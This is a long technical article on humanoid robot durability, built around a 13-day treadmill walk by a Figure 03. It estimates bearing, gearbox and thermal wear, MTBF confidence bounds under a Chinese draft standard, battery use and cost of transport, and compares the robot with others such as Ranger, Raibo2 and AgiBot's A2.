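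A robot does plenty of things that would move it down this table.

Carrying is the mildest of them. If the load on the joints grows in proportion to total weight, a 5 kg bag shortens bearing life by about a fifth, and a 16 kg box halves it.

Running is harder on the joints than walking. A person's foot presses on the ground with roughly 2.5 times body weight when running and a little over body weight when walking. If running doubles the load on a robot's joints, 190,000 running steps use as much bearing life as the entire 13-day walk. At 170 steps a minute, the robot would take those steps in about 18 hours.

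On stairs, the knee bends much more, and the robot has to lift itself with the knee bent. If the ground's force acts 15 cm from the knee instead of 5 cm, the torque triples, and 56,000 steps would wear the knee's bearings as much as the whole treadmill walk.

Occasional heavy steps also add a lot of wear. If one step in ten carries double the load, the bearings last only 59% as long, and those heavy steps do nearly half the damage.

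Falls don't fit the table because a single hard impact can dent a bearing or chip a gear tooth, and it may hit a shoulder or hand that level walking barely loads.

At best, the walk shows that the joints are durable under a light, regular load. Schock slightly overstates this result by taking it as proof that they are durable in general.

ISO (2007), the international standard for calculating bearing life, defines the basic rating at 90% reliability, so about one bearing in ten fails sooner than the formula predicts. The standard doesn't cover wear, corrosion or damage from stray electric currents. Most of a robot's joints also swing back and forth instead of turning full circles, which can squeeze the grease out from under the balls.

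Newer versions of the formula include a fatigue limit for bearings too. SKF reports tests on more than 8,000 bearings, and the results fit a curve that flattens at light loads, like the Wöhler curve. A clean, well-greased bearing may therefore hardly fatigue at all if its load is light enough. If walking on flat ground loads the Figure 03's bearings that lightly, even months of it could fail to show how well they would hold up on stairs.

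Cleanliness matters because specks of dirt dent the surface of a bearing, and fatigue now starts more often there than beneath it, according to SKF. A treadmill in a test area is presumably a cleaner place to walk than a house with a dog.

### How long gearboxes last

A gearbox usually lets a robot's motors spin much faster than its joints turn, so the parts on the motor side make far more revolutions than the robot takes strides. A common type of gearbox in robots is the strain wave gear, in which an oval bearing turns inside a thin, toothed steel cup and flexes it against an outer ring.

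Machine Design's *Strain Wave Gearing*, a guide sponsored by the gear maker Harmonic Drive, says the cup doesn't fail from fatigue if the gear is correctly mounted and stays within its torque limits. The life rating depends on the oval bearing, whose life follows the cube rule. At the rated torque and 2,000 revolutions per minute, the rating is 10,000 hours, or 1.2 billion revolutions.

If the robot's knee used such a gear, with the motor turning 100 times for each turn of the joint, bending the knee by 60 degrees and straightening it again would take about 33 motor revolutions. At one bend per stride, the motor would make about 25 million revolutions over the 13 days. That is only 2% of the rated life, and even at double the rated torque it would be 17%.

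If a gear of this kind had broken on the treadmill, ordinary bearing fatigue would be an unlikely cause, and faulty assembly or poor lubrication would be better guesses. *Comprehensive Analysis of Major Fault-to-Failure Mechanisms in Harmonic Drives* (Guida, Bertolino and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the causes of wear, pitting and cracks in these gears. The team examined failed parts and modeled the faults, focusing on the UR5, an industrial robot arm made to work alongside people. The manufacturer's guide is more reassuring, but it is compatible with these findings because its promise covers only gears that are mounted correctly and not overloaded.

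Guida and colleagues also point out that a robot's control software can mask wear. When a worn bearing makes a joint harder to turn, the software raises the motor current to compensate, and the robot moves as before. A Figure 03 that was still walking on day 13 could therefore have had badly worn joints. The company could check by comparing each motor's current on the first and last days at the same belt speed. This comparison is easy on a steady treadmill and would be much more informative about wear than the step count.

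Companies rarely publish how long their gearboxes last, but Kapa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *BiPathCPG*, wore out two small ones on a test bench. Both were 3D-printed in plastic for legged robots, one with a new design and the other with a conventional design for comparison. Each swung a 1 kg weight back and forth on an arm.

With a 30 cm arm, the torque peaked at about 8 N·m, and both gearboxes ran for 12 hours, or about 13,000 swings, with negligible wear. With a 75 cm arm, the peak rose to about 28 N·m. The new gearbox lasted 45 minutes (about 920 swings) and the conventional one lasted 37 minutes (about 750 swings). So 3.5 times the torque shortened gearbox life by a factor of at least 14, and probably more, since neither gearbox had failed when the 30 cm test ended.

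Steel gears last far longer than plastic ones, so these lifetimes can't be used to estimate how long the Figure 03's would last. But two details probably apply to metal gearboxes as well. First, only about 11 of the 28 N·m came from the weight of the load and the arm, and the rest came from reversing the swing. A leg also reverses direction in every stride, which takes more torque the faster it moves. Second, the same small gear stripped in both gearboxes. It was the most heavily loaded one, and the other gears in the new design were barely worn.

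### Heat is a separate limit

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Producing 26% more torque therefore generates 59% more heat, and doubling the torque generates four times as much.

A joint can push much harder for a moment than it can all day. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) distinguishes peak torque, produced in bursts shorter than half a second, from continuous torque, which the motor can sustain without heat forcing it to reduce its output.

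A working motor warms up until it loses heat as fast as it produces it. Its time constant is how long it takes to get 63% of the way to that final temperature, and after three time constants it is 95% of the way. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) found time constants of tens of minutes in the four-legged Unitree Go2 in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*. A motor with a 30-minute time constant would nearly reach its final temperature in an hour and a half.

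The Figure 03 is much heavier than a Go2 and may warm up more slowly. But even with a time constant of two hours, its motors would have come close to their final temperatures within six hours. The first day of the treadmill walk was therefore a good test of thermal balance, and the other 12 days added little to it. Those later days were more useful for testing wear, which barely begins on the first day.

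Heat is also easier to predict from short tests. Ségas and colleagues built a model of the Go2 that calculates all 12 motor temperatures from torque, joint speed and a few other measurements, with a typical error below 1°C. *RAIPAL* (2026) reports similarly close predictions for a humanoid arm, in tests that ran each joint at the highest torque the model predicted it could sustain.

A robot has to stop when its hottest joint overheats, even if the others are cool. The Go2 shuts down when any motor reaches about 86°C. With an ordinary learned controller and a 5 kg load, it lasted 19 minutes at 1 m/s. Without the load, it lasted 111 minutes on a factory circuit that included stairs and ramps.

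Ségas and colleagues then trained a new controller to keep the hottest motors cooler. With the 5 kg load, the robot walked for 174 minutes before the battery ran out, and its hottest motor stayed 14°C below the limit. The robot had the same motors but walked more upright, so its legs needed less torque to hold it up.

Because gait affects motor heat this much, the Figure 03's result depends on its software as well as its motors. If the robot walked for nine days without long pauses, none of its leg motors overheated at that pace, in that room, with nothing to carry. That is useful to know, though a slow walk on a level belt is about the easiest case. A later rise in temperature could indicate wear, because worn joints need more current and so run hotter.

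### Overheating in a 1,500-meter race

Running robots reach the heat limit much sooner. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a Tiangong robot won the 1,500 meters in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, averaging 10.6 m/s, almost 15 times Figure 03's average speed over nine days.

Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which raced Tiangong robots, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that a robot may lean steeply into the bends on the first lap without falling (刘, 2026, *从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛，机器人一天多次刷新人类纪录*). After three or four laps, he said, its joints have been heating up the whole time, and the software and hardware have to work together to keep it equally stable. Teams have to compromise on pace because they want the robot to be fast without overheating its joints.

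The team from Honor, a Chinese phone maker that also builds robots, similarly described the 100 meters as a test of explosive power and the 400 meters as a balance between speed and cooling. The 1,500 meters added pacing, bends and endurance. Several teams didn't finish the 1,500-meter final, but Liu doesn't say whether heat was the reason.

Motors take tens of minutes to reach a steady temperature, but a sprinting motor can heat up considerably in a race of under two and a half minutes. Suppose it produces enough heat to end up 500°C above room temperature if it didn't burn out first. With a time constant of 20 minutes, it would already be about 55°C above room temperature at the finish line.

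Better cooling helps. Honor's Lightning, which won the Beijing half marathon in April in 50 minutes 26 seconds, had liquid-cooled motors, according to Scientific American (2026). Ségas and colleagues note that liquid cooling adds weight and cost and uses more power, which may be hard to justify in a robot that mostly walks around a kitchen.

### Figure 02's weakest part was in the arm

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the forearm was the part of the Figure 02 that failed most often at BMW's plant. A treadmill test would probably not have revealed this wear.

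The company says the forearm is difficult to build because it has to fit a lot into a small space, has to move the wrist in three directions, and has trouble getting rid of heat. It also contained a circuit board that passed messages between the robot's main computer and the wrist motors, and cables that flexed as the wrist moved.

For the Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables. Each wrist motor's controller now communicates directly with the main computer. Figure says this makes the wrist simpler and more reliable, and its heat easier to manage.

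Figure doesn't say whether the board overheated, the cables broke or something else caused the failures. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* links them to thermal stress, which fits the company's account. The redesign suggests that the board and the cables were at least part of the problem. Figure also gives no failure count, only the phrase "minimal hardware failures" for the whole deployment.

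Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots did the work at BMW. If they shared the estimated 1.2 million steps equally, each leg went through about 300,000 load cycles. A single robot on the treadmill would have put each leg through two and a half times as many cycles, though probably gentler ones.

At BMW, the robots' forearms failed more often than their legs, even though the forearms carry much less weight. The forearms pack motors, electronics and cables into a narrow tube and have to move them precisely all day.

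The treadmill walk barely used Figure 03's redesigned wrists. The 200 hours of parcel sorting in May are better evidence about them, although several robots shared that work.

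## Reliability: what one robot can show

Reliability is the chance that a machine works for a stated time under stated conditions. The word means very little without the time and the conditions. The same robot might have a 95% chance of walking for a day on a level treadmill and a 20% chance of working for a week in a house with stairs.

Durability is how long a machine lasts before it wears out or stops being worth repairing. Availability is the share of the time that it is in working order, which depends on how often it breaks and how quickly someone repairs it. A robot that fails once every 100 hours on average and takes a technician an hour to fix is available 99% of the time, and with enough spare parts it might last ten years. But if its failures come at random, it has only about a 4% chance of walking for 13 days without failing. A warehouse with a technician on site could tolerate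 that failure rate, but a household probably couldn't.

Engineers usually express how often a repairable machine breaks as its mean time between failures (MTBF), the operating hours divided by the number of failures. An MTBF of 1,000 hours doesn't promise 1,000 hours without trouble. If failures come at a constant rate, the chance of getting through t hours without one is

R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF)

where e is about 2.718. A robot with an MTBF of 1,000 hours therefore has a 73% chance of completing 13 days (312 hours) and only a 37% chance of reaching 1,000 hours.

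### Early defects, random failures and wear-out

A machine's failure rate usually changes with age. It is high at first because some units leave the factory with defects such as a loose screw or a bad solder joint. The rate falls as these units fail and technicians repair them. For a long period after that, failures have little to do with age. A static discharge might damage a circuit board, or a rare combination of sensor readings might trigger a software fault. Finally, parts wear out and the rate climbs again. Engineers call the graph of this pattern the bathtub curve, because it is high at both ends and flat in the middle.

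A 13-day walk should reveal most early defects in one robot's legs. It provides only a small sample of random failures, and it is long enough to wear out only the parts that wear quickly, since it amounts to between five months and two years of household walking under a light load.

Software doesn't wear out, but every update can introduce new defects. Figure can update its whole fleet at once, so a new defect could reach every robot on the same day, including those that had been working well for months.

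### How Figure tests its robots

Manufacturers use different tests for different phases of a machine's life. In burn-in, they run every new machine before delivery so that early defects show up in the factory. In an accelerated life test, they run a few machines or parts under more load, heat or use than normal so that they wear out sooner. They can also run a single machine until it breaks.

In spring 2026, Figure said it had more than 50 inspection points during assembly and ran over 80 functional tests on each finished robot. The tests include burn-in sessions of squats, shoulder presses and jogging that run for thousands of cycles.

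More than 80% of the robots passed inspection at the end of the line on the first attempt, and the company said that share was improving every week. eWeek describes the figure as the percentage of robots that pass final inspection, omitting that it counts only first attempts. Almost one robot in five may have needed repair or adjustment and could presumably pass afterward.

This yield is less alarming than it looks, because a humanoid has many parts that can fail a test. Figure's battery line had a first-pass yield of 99.3%. *BotQ*, Figure's announcement of its factory, equates 100,000 robots with 3 million actuators, or 30 per robot. If each actuator had the same yield as the batteries and nothing else went wrong, only 81% of robots would pass the first time. The yield also doesn't measure how often robots fail after delivery, and a factory with very strict tests could have a poor yield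 and still ship reliable robots.

The same announcement introduced a reliability team that runs "highly accelerated lifecycle tests" to learn how long the robot lasts. Its equipment includes high-temperature ovens, machines for testing actuators and tools for working out why a part failed. The team passes its results to the robot's designers to help them meet the company's reliability targets, which the announcement doesn't give.

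An oven saves time because many chemical processes that damage electronics run faster when hot. SAIAS's *Testing and Evaluation of Mean Time Between Failures for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a draft standard that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association released for comment, gives the usual formula for how much faster:

Acceleration = e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures T are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy needed to start the damaging process. The draft recommends 0.7 electronvolts for E, which means that raising the temperature from 25 to 55°C speeds up aging about 12 times. For gearboxes, the draft applies the same cube rule as for bearings and multiplies the result by the speed ratio. A strain wave gear running at double speed and double torque therefore ages 16 times as fast, so 13 days on a test bench represent about seven months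 at the original speed and torque.

Each of these factors applies to one kind of damage, so no single factor covers a whole robot. For example, heat that ages a circuit board 12 times as fast doesn't bend a cable more often. Too much heat or load can also cause failures that would never occur in normal use.

The treadmill walk was a mildly accelerated test, and a run to failure if Figure continued until the robot failed. The load was ordinary, but the robot averaged 115,000 steps a day, 23 times as many as a household robot taking 5,000. SAIAS lists more frequent and longer movement among its methods for speeding up a test. This speeds up damage that depends on the number of steps, but seals that harden with age still aged only 13 days.

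Figure couldn't give every robot this test. At one new robot an hour, a 13-day burn-in would keep 312 treadmills occupied day and night. It would also use up part of each robot's life before delivery.

### What 312 hours without a failure would show

The calculation depends on whether the robot failed during the 13 days, which is still unconfirmed. It assumes that the robot walked for all 312 hours without failing and that its failure rate is constant.

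With no failures, we can't calculate an MTBF by division. But we can ask how low it could be before 312 trouble-free hours would be an implausible stroke of luck. By convention, statisticians set the limit at a 5% chance:

e^(−312/MTBF) = 0.05

MTBF = 312 ÷ 3.0 = 104 hours

The 3.0 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded to one decimal place. So we could say with 95% confidence that the MTBF is at least 104 hours, or a little over four days, which is only a third of the length of the walk.

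The same reasoning applied to steps gives at most 3.0 failures per 1.5 million steps, or two per million. A household robot that took 5,000 steps a day and failed at that rate would break down about every 100 days.

The 104 hours is a lower bound, and the true MTBF could be far higher, but the walk was too short to tell. A robot with an MTBF of 1,000 hours would complete it 73% of the time and one with an MTBF of 10,000 hours 97% of the time, so one success barely helps distinguish between them. To show an MTBF of at least 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, the robot would have to walk for about 3,000 hours, or 125 days, without failing.

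If the robot stood still for around 50 hours, as the slowdown after day nine suggests it may have, only 262 hours count and the lower bound drops to 87 hours. The upper limit of two failures per million steps doesn't change, because it depends on the number of steps.

Figure has much better data. Its first 350 robots, all running at once, would accumulate 312 hours of combined running time in 53 minutes. Figure says its fleet software monitors each robot's health and that the company tracks and analyzes failures in the field. It could therefore probably calculate an MTBF for the Figure 03 today, broken down by part. Its account of running more robots for longer mentions failures "that were invisible at a smaller scale", but doesn't include a failure count.

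A thousand robots that each run for one hour accumulate 1,000 fleet hours but provide no information about how a robot performs in its second hour. The treadmill test provides little data on random failures, but it does show what happens to one robot as it keeps running.

### How a failure changes the bound

For a test of fixed length in which engineers repair the robot and carry on, the lower bound is

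MTBF ≥ 2T/χ²

T is the number of operating hours. The value of χ² comes from a standard statistical table and increases with the number of failures. It is 5.99 for no failures and 9.49 for one. SAIAS uses the same formula.

| Failures in 312 hours | Hours per failure | MTBF, 95% lower bound | Failures per million steps, 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 104 hours | 2.0 |
| 1 | 312 | 66 hours | 3.2 |
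| 2 | 156 | 50 hours | 4.2 |
| 3 | 104 | 40 hours | 5.2 |

One repaired failure reduces the lower bound on MTBF by more than a third. It also gives an upper bound, which a run without failures can't. A robot with an MTBF above about 6,100 hours would have less than a 5% chance of failing in 13 days, so a single breakdown would make an MTBF that high implausible.

The lower bound stays at 104 hours even if the test ended because the robot broke down on day 13. The robot would still have walked for 312 hours before its first failure, and an unreliable robot is equally unlikely to last that long whether it then breaks down or is switched off. A repair on day five would affect the bound more.

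All of this depends on what counts as a failure. SAIAS counts any loss of function, even a partial one, any measurement outside the specification, and any part that comes loose, cracks or breaks. It also counts software faults and cases where the robot stops for no known reason and works again after a reset. A breakdown of the test equipment doesn't count, so a worn-out treadmill would reduce the robot's operating hours without adding to its failures.

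By those rules, a robot could fail without anyone noticing it on video. Figure has written software that lets a robot keep working at reduced performance after a non-critical fault, but SAIAS would still record the partial loss of function. Under the draft, engineers may also replace failed parts, but not parts that have merely deteriorated within their limits. If someone replaced a worn but working ankle motor as a precaution, the result would no longer meet the standard.

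The draft also weights failures by severity. The loss of a main part counts as 1, damage to an ordinary part as 0.5, and a fault with little effect on performance as 0.2. A failure that endangers people or writes off the robot counts as 10 and ends the test immediately. The weights help compare repair costs, but ten faults with little effect count as much as the loss of two main parts, so the final number is no longer strictly a time between failures.

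### Why it takes 29 robots

The 104-hour bound assumes that the robot is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its 300th. The bathtub curve gives good reason to doubt that. SAIAS makes the same assumption, but if failures cluster at the start or increase with wear, it recommends using a different model or recalculating without the early failures.

Without the assumption, we can't turn hours into a failure rate and can only count how many robots completed the 13 days. Suppose Figure wants to show that at least 90% of its robots would finish. If the true share were exactly 90%, the chance that n robots all succeed would be 0.9^n, which is 5.2% for 28 robots and 4.7% for 29. Showing 90% survival with 95% confidence therefore takes 29 robots with no failures, or 46 with one failure.

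For one robot, the same calculation gives a survival rate of at least 5%. The experiment shows, at most, that one of Figure's robots can withstand prolonged movement, though Handley concludes that it shows this for Figure's robots in general. Other Figure 03s are very likely to do better than 5% because they share a design and a factory, but that is an engineering judgment, not a statistical result.

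The 29 robots would also have to be a random sample of normal production. Nobody outside Figure knows how it chose the robot on the treadmill. If engineers picked one that was already running well, it had a better chance of finishing the walk than one straight off the line. SAIAS requires random selection from a batch that has passed factory inspection, with at least two robots from each batch except in small production runs.

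At its reported production rate, Figure builds 29 robots in little more than a day, though the test would also need treadmills and somebody to watch the robots. One robot walking continuously for just over a year would provide the same evidence if its failure rate stayed constant, but some parts would probably start to wear out in that time and change the rate.

### What one robot can find

An engineer at Figure might reasonably reply that none of this matters, because Adcock described a test to failure, not a measurement of MTBF. Such a test is meant to find the weakest part, and one robot can do that.

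The reply is largely right. If a design flaw makes the same ankle cable break in every robot after about 200 hours, testing the first robot on the treadmill will reveal it, and testing the other 28 would only confirm it at great expense. Engineers can then strengthen the cable, restart the test and find the next weakest part. They can improve a robot considerably this way without knowing its MTBF.

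One robot is much less useful for finding rare, random faults. If a fault occurs once every 100 hours on average, a 13-day walk has a 96% chance of revealing it. The chance falls to 27% for a fault that occurs every 1,000 hours and 3% for one that occurs every 10,000 hours. That last fault would still matter a great deal to a company running 1,000 robots nonstop, because it would occur in the fleet every ten hours on average.

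A single breakdown can also be misleading. The cable may have broken because the design bends it too sharply, or because someone on the assembly line pinched it. Close inspection often shows which. If it doesn't, testing a second robot helps, because two robots that break in the same place probably share a design flaw.

If the robot was still working properly on day 13, the test had not yet shown how it fails, and the next step would be to tilt the treadmill or give the robot something heavy to carry.

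### Targets, standards and other makers' data

SAIAS sets a target MTBF of at least 1,000 hours for humanoids. That is modest by industrial standards, since makers of factory robot arms often quote tens of thousands of hours. (The draft borrows from standards for industrial robots and driverless carts, and still says "industrial robot" in two of its definitions.)

To show a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours under the draft's default plan, a manufacturer needs 1,610 operating hours without a failure, which two robots could complete in about 34 days. A comparable plan allows one failure in 2,990 hours. The treadmill walk covers 19% of the 1,610 hours.

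The default plan is less strict than the 95% level used above, because a robot with a true MTBF of exactly 1,000 hours has a 20% chance of passing. A good robot can also easily fail, since it needs a true MTBF of 7,220 hours to have an 80% chance of passing. A manufacturer that is confident in its product would do better to pay for a longer test that allows a failure or two.

The draft also requires test conditions that match real use, so a treadmill walk of any length wouldn't qualify. Tasks and floor surfaces have to appear in the proportions the robot will encounter, and the routine has to include charging. For household robots, testers also have to include disturbances such as a person bumping into the robot or the network going down.

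Its companion, SAIAS's *Reliability test and evaluation for mechatronic joints* (2025), recommends an MTBF of at least 10,000 hours for a single joint. That minimum is too low for the whole-robot target of 1,000 hours if a robot has 30 joints and any one of them can put it out of action. The joints' failure rates add up, so the joints alone would give the robot an MTBF of 10,000 ÷ 30 = 333 hours. To reach 1,000 hours, each joint would need an MTBF of at least 30,000 hours, even with no failures in the battery, computer or software.

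The walk can also bound the MTBF of individual joints. With the usual six joints in each leg, 312 hours of walking gives 3,744 joint-hours. If no leg joint failed, the average MTBF of a leg joint is at least 1,250 hours, an eighth of the recommended value. The evidence is consistent with joints that easily meet the recommendation or fall far short of it.

National bodies are working on standards too. In an interview by 杨 (2026) for a Chinese electronics newspaper, an official described the work of a humanoid robot committee that China's industry ministry set up in December 2025. The committee published an overall plan for standards in February 2026, with working groups for parts, whole robots and safety, among others. In Germany, Fraunhofer IPA (2026), an applied research institute, has developed a benchmark that lets manufacturers and buyers have humanoids independently examined. Its named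 criteria include energy efficiency, cleanroom compatibility and data security, none of which measures how often a robot breaks down.

Other manufacturers have published operating hours more readily than failures. According to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*, Agility Robotics' Digit, a warehouse and factory humanoid, has accumulated over 65,000 operating hours at customers' sites. That is more than 200 times the length of the treadmill walk, and it would be enough to estimate MTBF very well if the number of failures were also known. For example, the estimate would be 1,000 hours if there had been 65 failures, but only 100 hours if there had been 650.

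IIoT World also reports that AgiBot's G2 ran for 140 hours on a consumer electronics production line with a success rate of 99.9%. That rate measures how often the robot completes its task, not how often its hardware fails. A robot can drop one part in a thousand with no hardware fault, or break a gear after a perfect run. If the G2 had no hardware failures in those 140 hours, the lower bound on its MTBF would be 47 hours.

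Figure's most informative published record is for the older Figure 02, which had only a few hardware failures in more than 1,250 hours at BMW, according to heise online. If "a few" means two to five, the mean time between failures was roughly 250 to 625 hours, or one failure every 5 to 12 weeks at the factory's 50 hours a week. This estimate is rough because "a few" is vague, but it is based on robots doing a job and includes their failures.

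## Power: cable, battery and distance per charge

The Figure 03 on the treadmill could keep walking because it was connected to a cable. On battery power, even a robot that never breaks down has to recharge every few hours.

Nobody outside Figure knows exactly what the cable did. Le Fil Robotique takes the cable's appearance in the time-lapse video as a sign that the robot didn't depend on its own battery. Schock concludes that buyers can't learn anything about battery life from the distance. That holds however Figure wired the robot, because with any outside supply the distance no longer depends on battery size.

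The battery most likely stayed in the robot and the cable kept charging it. This would need the fewest changes to the robot. The battery would also absorb the current that the leg motors send back into the system when a swinging leg slows down. An ordinary power supply may shut down when it receives that current.

The cable may instead have powered the motors directly, with the battery disconnected or removed. Figure could also have plugged the robot in for only part of the walk, since a short time-lapse can't show every hour of nine days.

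### Sixty-two charges

Figure 03's battery stores 2.3 kWh, enough for "5 hours of run time at peak performance", according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*. That is an average of 460 watts, about what a gaming PC uses.

At that rate, 13 days (312 hours) of running would take about 62 charges. At the nine-day average of 2.6 km/h, each charge would last 13 km, or about 28,000 steps. The robot slowed down or stopped after day nine, so 52 charges would have covered the 679 km if it used no power while standing still.

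All of this depends on the five-hour figure, and it isn't clear what that figure describes. "At peak performance" suggests that the robot runs for five hours when working hard and longer when it isn't, but Schock reads five hours as the maximum.

The best evidence from actual use favors Schock's reading. When several Figure 03s took turns sorting packages and recharging in May, a battery lasted about four hours, according to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. At four hours per charge, the treadmill walk would take 78 charges, each covering about 10 km. But the robots may have stopped to recharge before their batteries were empty. If they stopped with a fifth of the charge left, a full charge would last five hours, matching the five-hour claim.

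The 2 kW charging stand, which works through coils in the robot's feet, would take at least 69 minutes for a full charge, and probably longer because charging slows as a battery fills. Figure says the robot can work almost continuously if it spends some of its time on a charging mat. By the company's numbers, it would need about 14 minutes of charging for every hour of running.

The coils couldn't have charged the robot while it walked unless Figure had built a special treadmill. The nine-day distance alone doesn't rule out charging breaks, though. If the robot alternated five hours of walking with 69 minutes on the stand, it would have walked 81% of the time and needed to average 3.2 km/h while walking to cover 560 km. That is below the 1.2 m/s (4.3 km/h) that Figure lists as its speed. But the cable in the video makes charging breaks unlikely.

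A home robot would use little of its battery on walking. At 5,000 steps a day, it would walk for less than an hour at the treadmill pace, which would take less than a fifth of a charge. The rest would go to standing, handling things and powering its computers, so running time per charge matters more to a buyer than distance.

### Why a wear test needs a cable

If the aim is to break a leg joint, time on a charging stand is wasted. On battery power, even with the fastest possible charging, the robot would have spent more than two of the 13 days standing still. Breaks would also let the motors cool, making it harder to tell whether a joint could stay at its working temperature for days.

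A cable also provides a steady supply, so engineers can largely rule out the battery as the cause of a stumble. A battery's voltage drops as it empties, which reduces how fast the motors can turn under load. If the robot stumbled at the end of a charge, the cause might be a weak battery, a worn joint or the controller's response to either.

The test provides little information about the battery, including how it ages. Lithium-ion batteries lose capacity as they charge and discharge, and a pack kept nearly full on a charger avoids most of that wear. It still ages a little, because these batteries also deteriorate with time, especially when warm and full.

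Thirteen days on battery power wouldn't have shown much about battery aging either. As a rough guide, a lithium-ion pack might lose a fifth of its capacity over 1,000 full charges, and the walk would have used only 62. A robot that worked around the clock, stopping only to charge, would reach 1,000 charges in about eight and a half months. Wear at that rate matters to a factory owner, but Figure's battery announcement doesn't give the number of charges the pack should last.

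The walk also didn't test charging. A robot in a home has to detect that its battery is low, find the charging stand, step onto it accurately enough for the coils to line up, and then go back to work. It would have to do this hundreds of times a year without anyone correcting its foot placement.

If Figure removed the battery, the robot was lighter during the test. The company doesn't give the pack's weight, but at 150 to 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable guess for a sturdy pack, it would be 12 to 15 kg, or a fifth to a quarter of the robot's weight. Because bearing life varies with the inverse cube of load, removing that much weight would roughly double the bearings' life and make the treadmill result less impressive.

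The battery pack probably stayed in the robot. Figure built the pack's steel and aluminum case as a load-bearing part of the torso, so engineers who removed it would have to replace it with something equally stiff. They could use an empty case, and could add ballast to restore the weight, but they had no obvious reason to do so.

### Cost of transport

To compare how efficiently machines move, engineers use the cost of transport:

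Cost of transport = power ÷ (weight × speed)

Cost of transport is power in watts divided by the product of weight in newtons and speed in meters per second, so it has no units. A value of 1 means that moving the machine a kilometer along the ground takes as much energy as lifting it a kilometer.

Figure lists the robot's weight as 61 kg, which is 598 newtons. Using 460 watts and the treadmill's nine-day average of 0.72 m/s, we get

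460 ÷ (598 × 0.72) = 1.07

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Running time per charge | Average power | Cost of transport at 0.72 m/s | Cost of transport at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 460 W | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 4 hours | 575 W | 1.33 | 0.80 |

All of these numbers are based on the assumptions that the robot can use the entire 2.3 kWh, that the stated running time applies to steady walking, and that the average power is the same at both speeds. The last assumption can't be quite right, because faster walking takes more power. But some of the power doesn't depend on speed, and it adds more to the cost of transport at a slower pace because the robot covers fewer meters in the same time. If the computers and sensors used 200 watts, which is a guess, they alone would add 0.46 to the cost of transport at the treadmill pace and 0.28 at 1.2 m/s.

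A person walking at a comfortable speed has a cost of transport of around 0.3, counting the energy in food. The robot's is 1.07, which means it uses about 177 watt-hours per kilometer. A small electric car uses a similar amount but weighs nearly 30 times as much.

With the cable in place, Figure could easily have replaced this estimate with a measurement. It could have put an energy meter on the supply, subtracted the charger's losses, and divided the result by the robot's weight and the distance walked. At 460 watts for 13 days, the meter would have shown about 144 kWh, which costs roughly $25 at US household prices.

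### How far robots have gone on one charge

For a given battery, the distance a robot can cover on one charge depends on its weight and its cost of transport. A long distance on one charge is therefore good evidence of efficiency, but it may put only a few hours of wear on the robot.

Ranger, a walking robot from Andy Ruina's lab at Cornell University, covered 40.5 miles (65.2 km) on one charge in May 2011. *Robot walks a 40.5-mile ultramarathon without recharge* (2011) reports that it started just after 2 p.m. and walked 307.75 laps of an indoor track before stopping abruptly the following evening. The walk took 30 hours, 49 minutes and 2 seconds, and nobody touched the robot.

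On one charge, Ranger walked five times as far as Figure 03 probably could, but Ranger is a much simpler machine, built only to walk efficiently. It has no arms or head, and its four legs move in two pairs, so it can't easily tip sideways.

The Korean robot dog Raibo2 covered less distance but ran much faster and over hills. On 17 November 2024, it finished a marathon in Sangju, South Korea, in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on one charge. Its developers call it the first four-legged robot to complete an official marathon without recharging, according to Live Science's *South Korean 'robot dog' became first to run a marathon*. They published the research behind it in September 2026.

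Choongin Lee, the study's lead author, and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) began by working out where a walking robot's energy goes. About two-thirds becomes heat in the motors and the electronics that drive them, according to Krywko's *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*. The rest is lost to gear friction, slipping feet and the impact of each step.

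The Raibo2 team made the robot's legs lighter and used the weight they saved for a bigger battery. They chose motors that need less current for the same torque, and trained the controller to put the feet down softly and avoid slipping and overheating. Raibo2 also recovers some energy when it runs downhill, which a robot on a level treadmill can't do.

Raibo2 uses less energy per kilogram and meter than an average human runner. Running takes a person about one kilocalorie per kilogram per kilometer, a cost of transport of 0.43, so Raibo2's must be lower. Krywko puts the robot's projected range at around 40 miles, about three times that of other four-legged robots.

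Raibo2 had a lot of human help, but none of it involved power. It carried a camera but had no software to interpret the road, so a person steered it by remote control. KAIST describes a team of a controller, a camera operator and a crowd manager, who worked in 10 km stretches. Lee expects more autonomy to use more power, which is one reason to be careful when comparing Raibo2 with a robot that runs a large AI model on board.

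To walk a marathon on its present battery, Figure 03 would need a cost of transport of 0.33. It would have to cut its energy use per kilometer by almost 70% from the treadmill-pace estimate, or by about half if it can really walk at 1.2 m/s for five hours.

### Changing batteries on the way

If a crew can change a robot's battery, how far the robot can walk depends on whether its other parts keep working and whether the crew keeps up with the battery changes, not on the size of the battery.

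AgiBot's A2 walked its record 106 km this way in November 2025. Heise's *Guinness World Record* reports that the battery lasts three hours and that AgiBot changed it several times without stopping the robot, but hasn't disclosed how many times. If a charge lasts at most three hours, the 56-hour walk took at least 18 changes, and the robot averaged less than 6 km per charge.

The A2 can navigate to preset destinations on its own, so it needed less steering than Raibo2. According to Guinness World Records' *Longest journey walked by a humanoid robot*, AgiBot prepared for the walk by spending April and May 2025 improving the robot's ability to operate for hundreds of hours without falling, and in August the A2 walked by itself for 24 hours in hot weather. heise reports that the robot that made the record walk was an ordinary production model.

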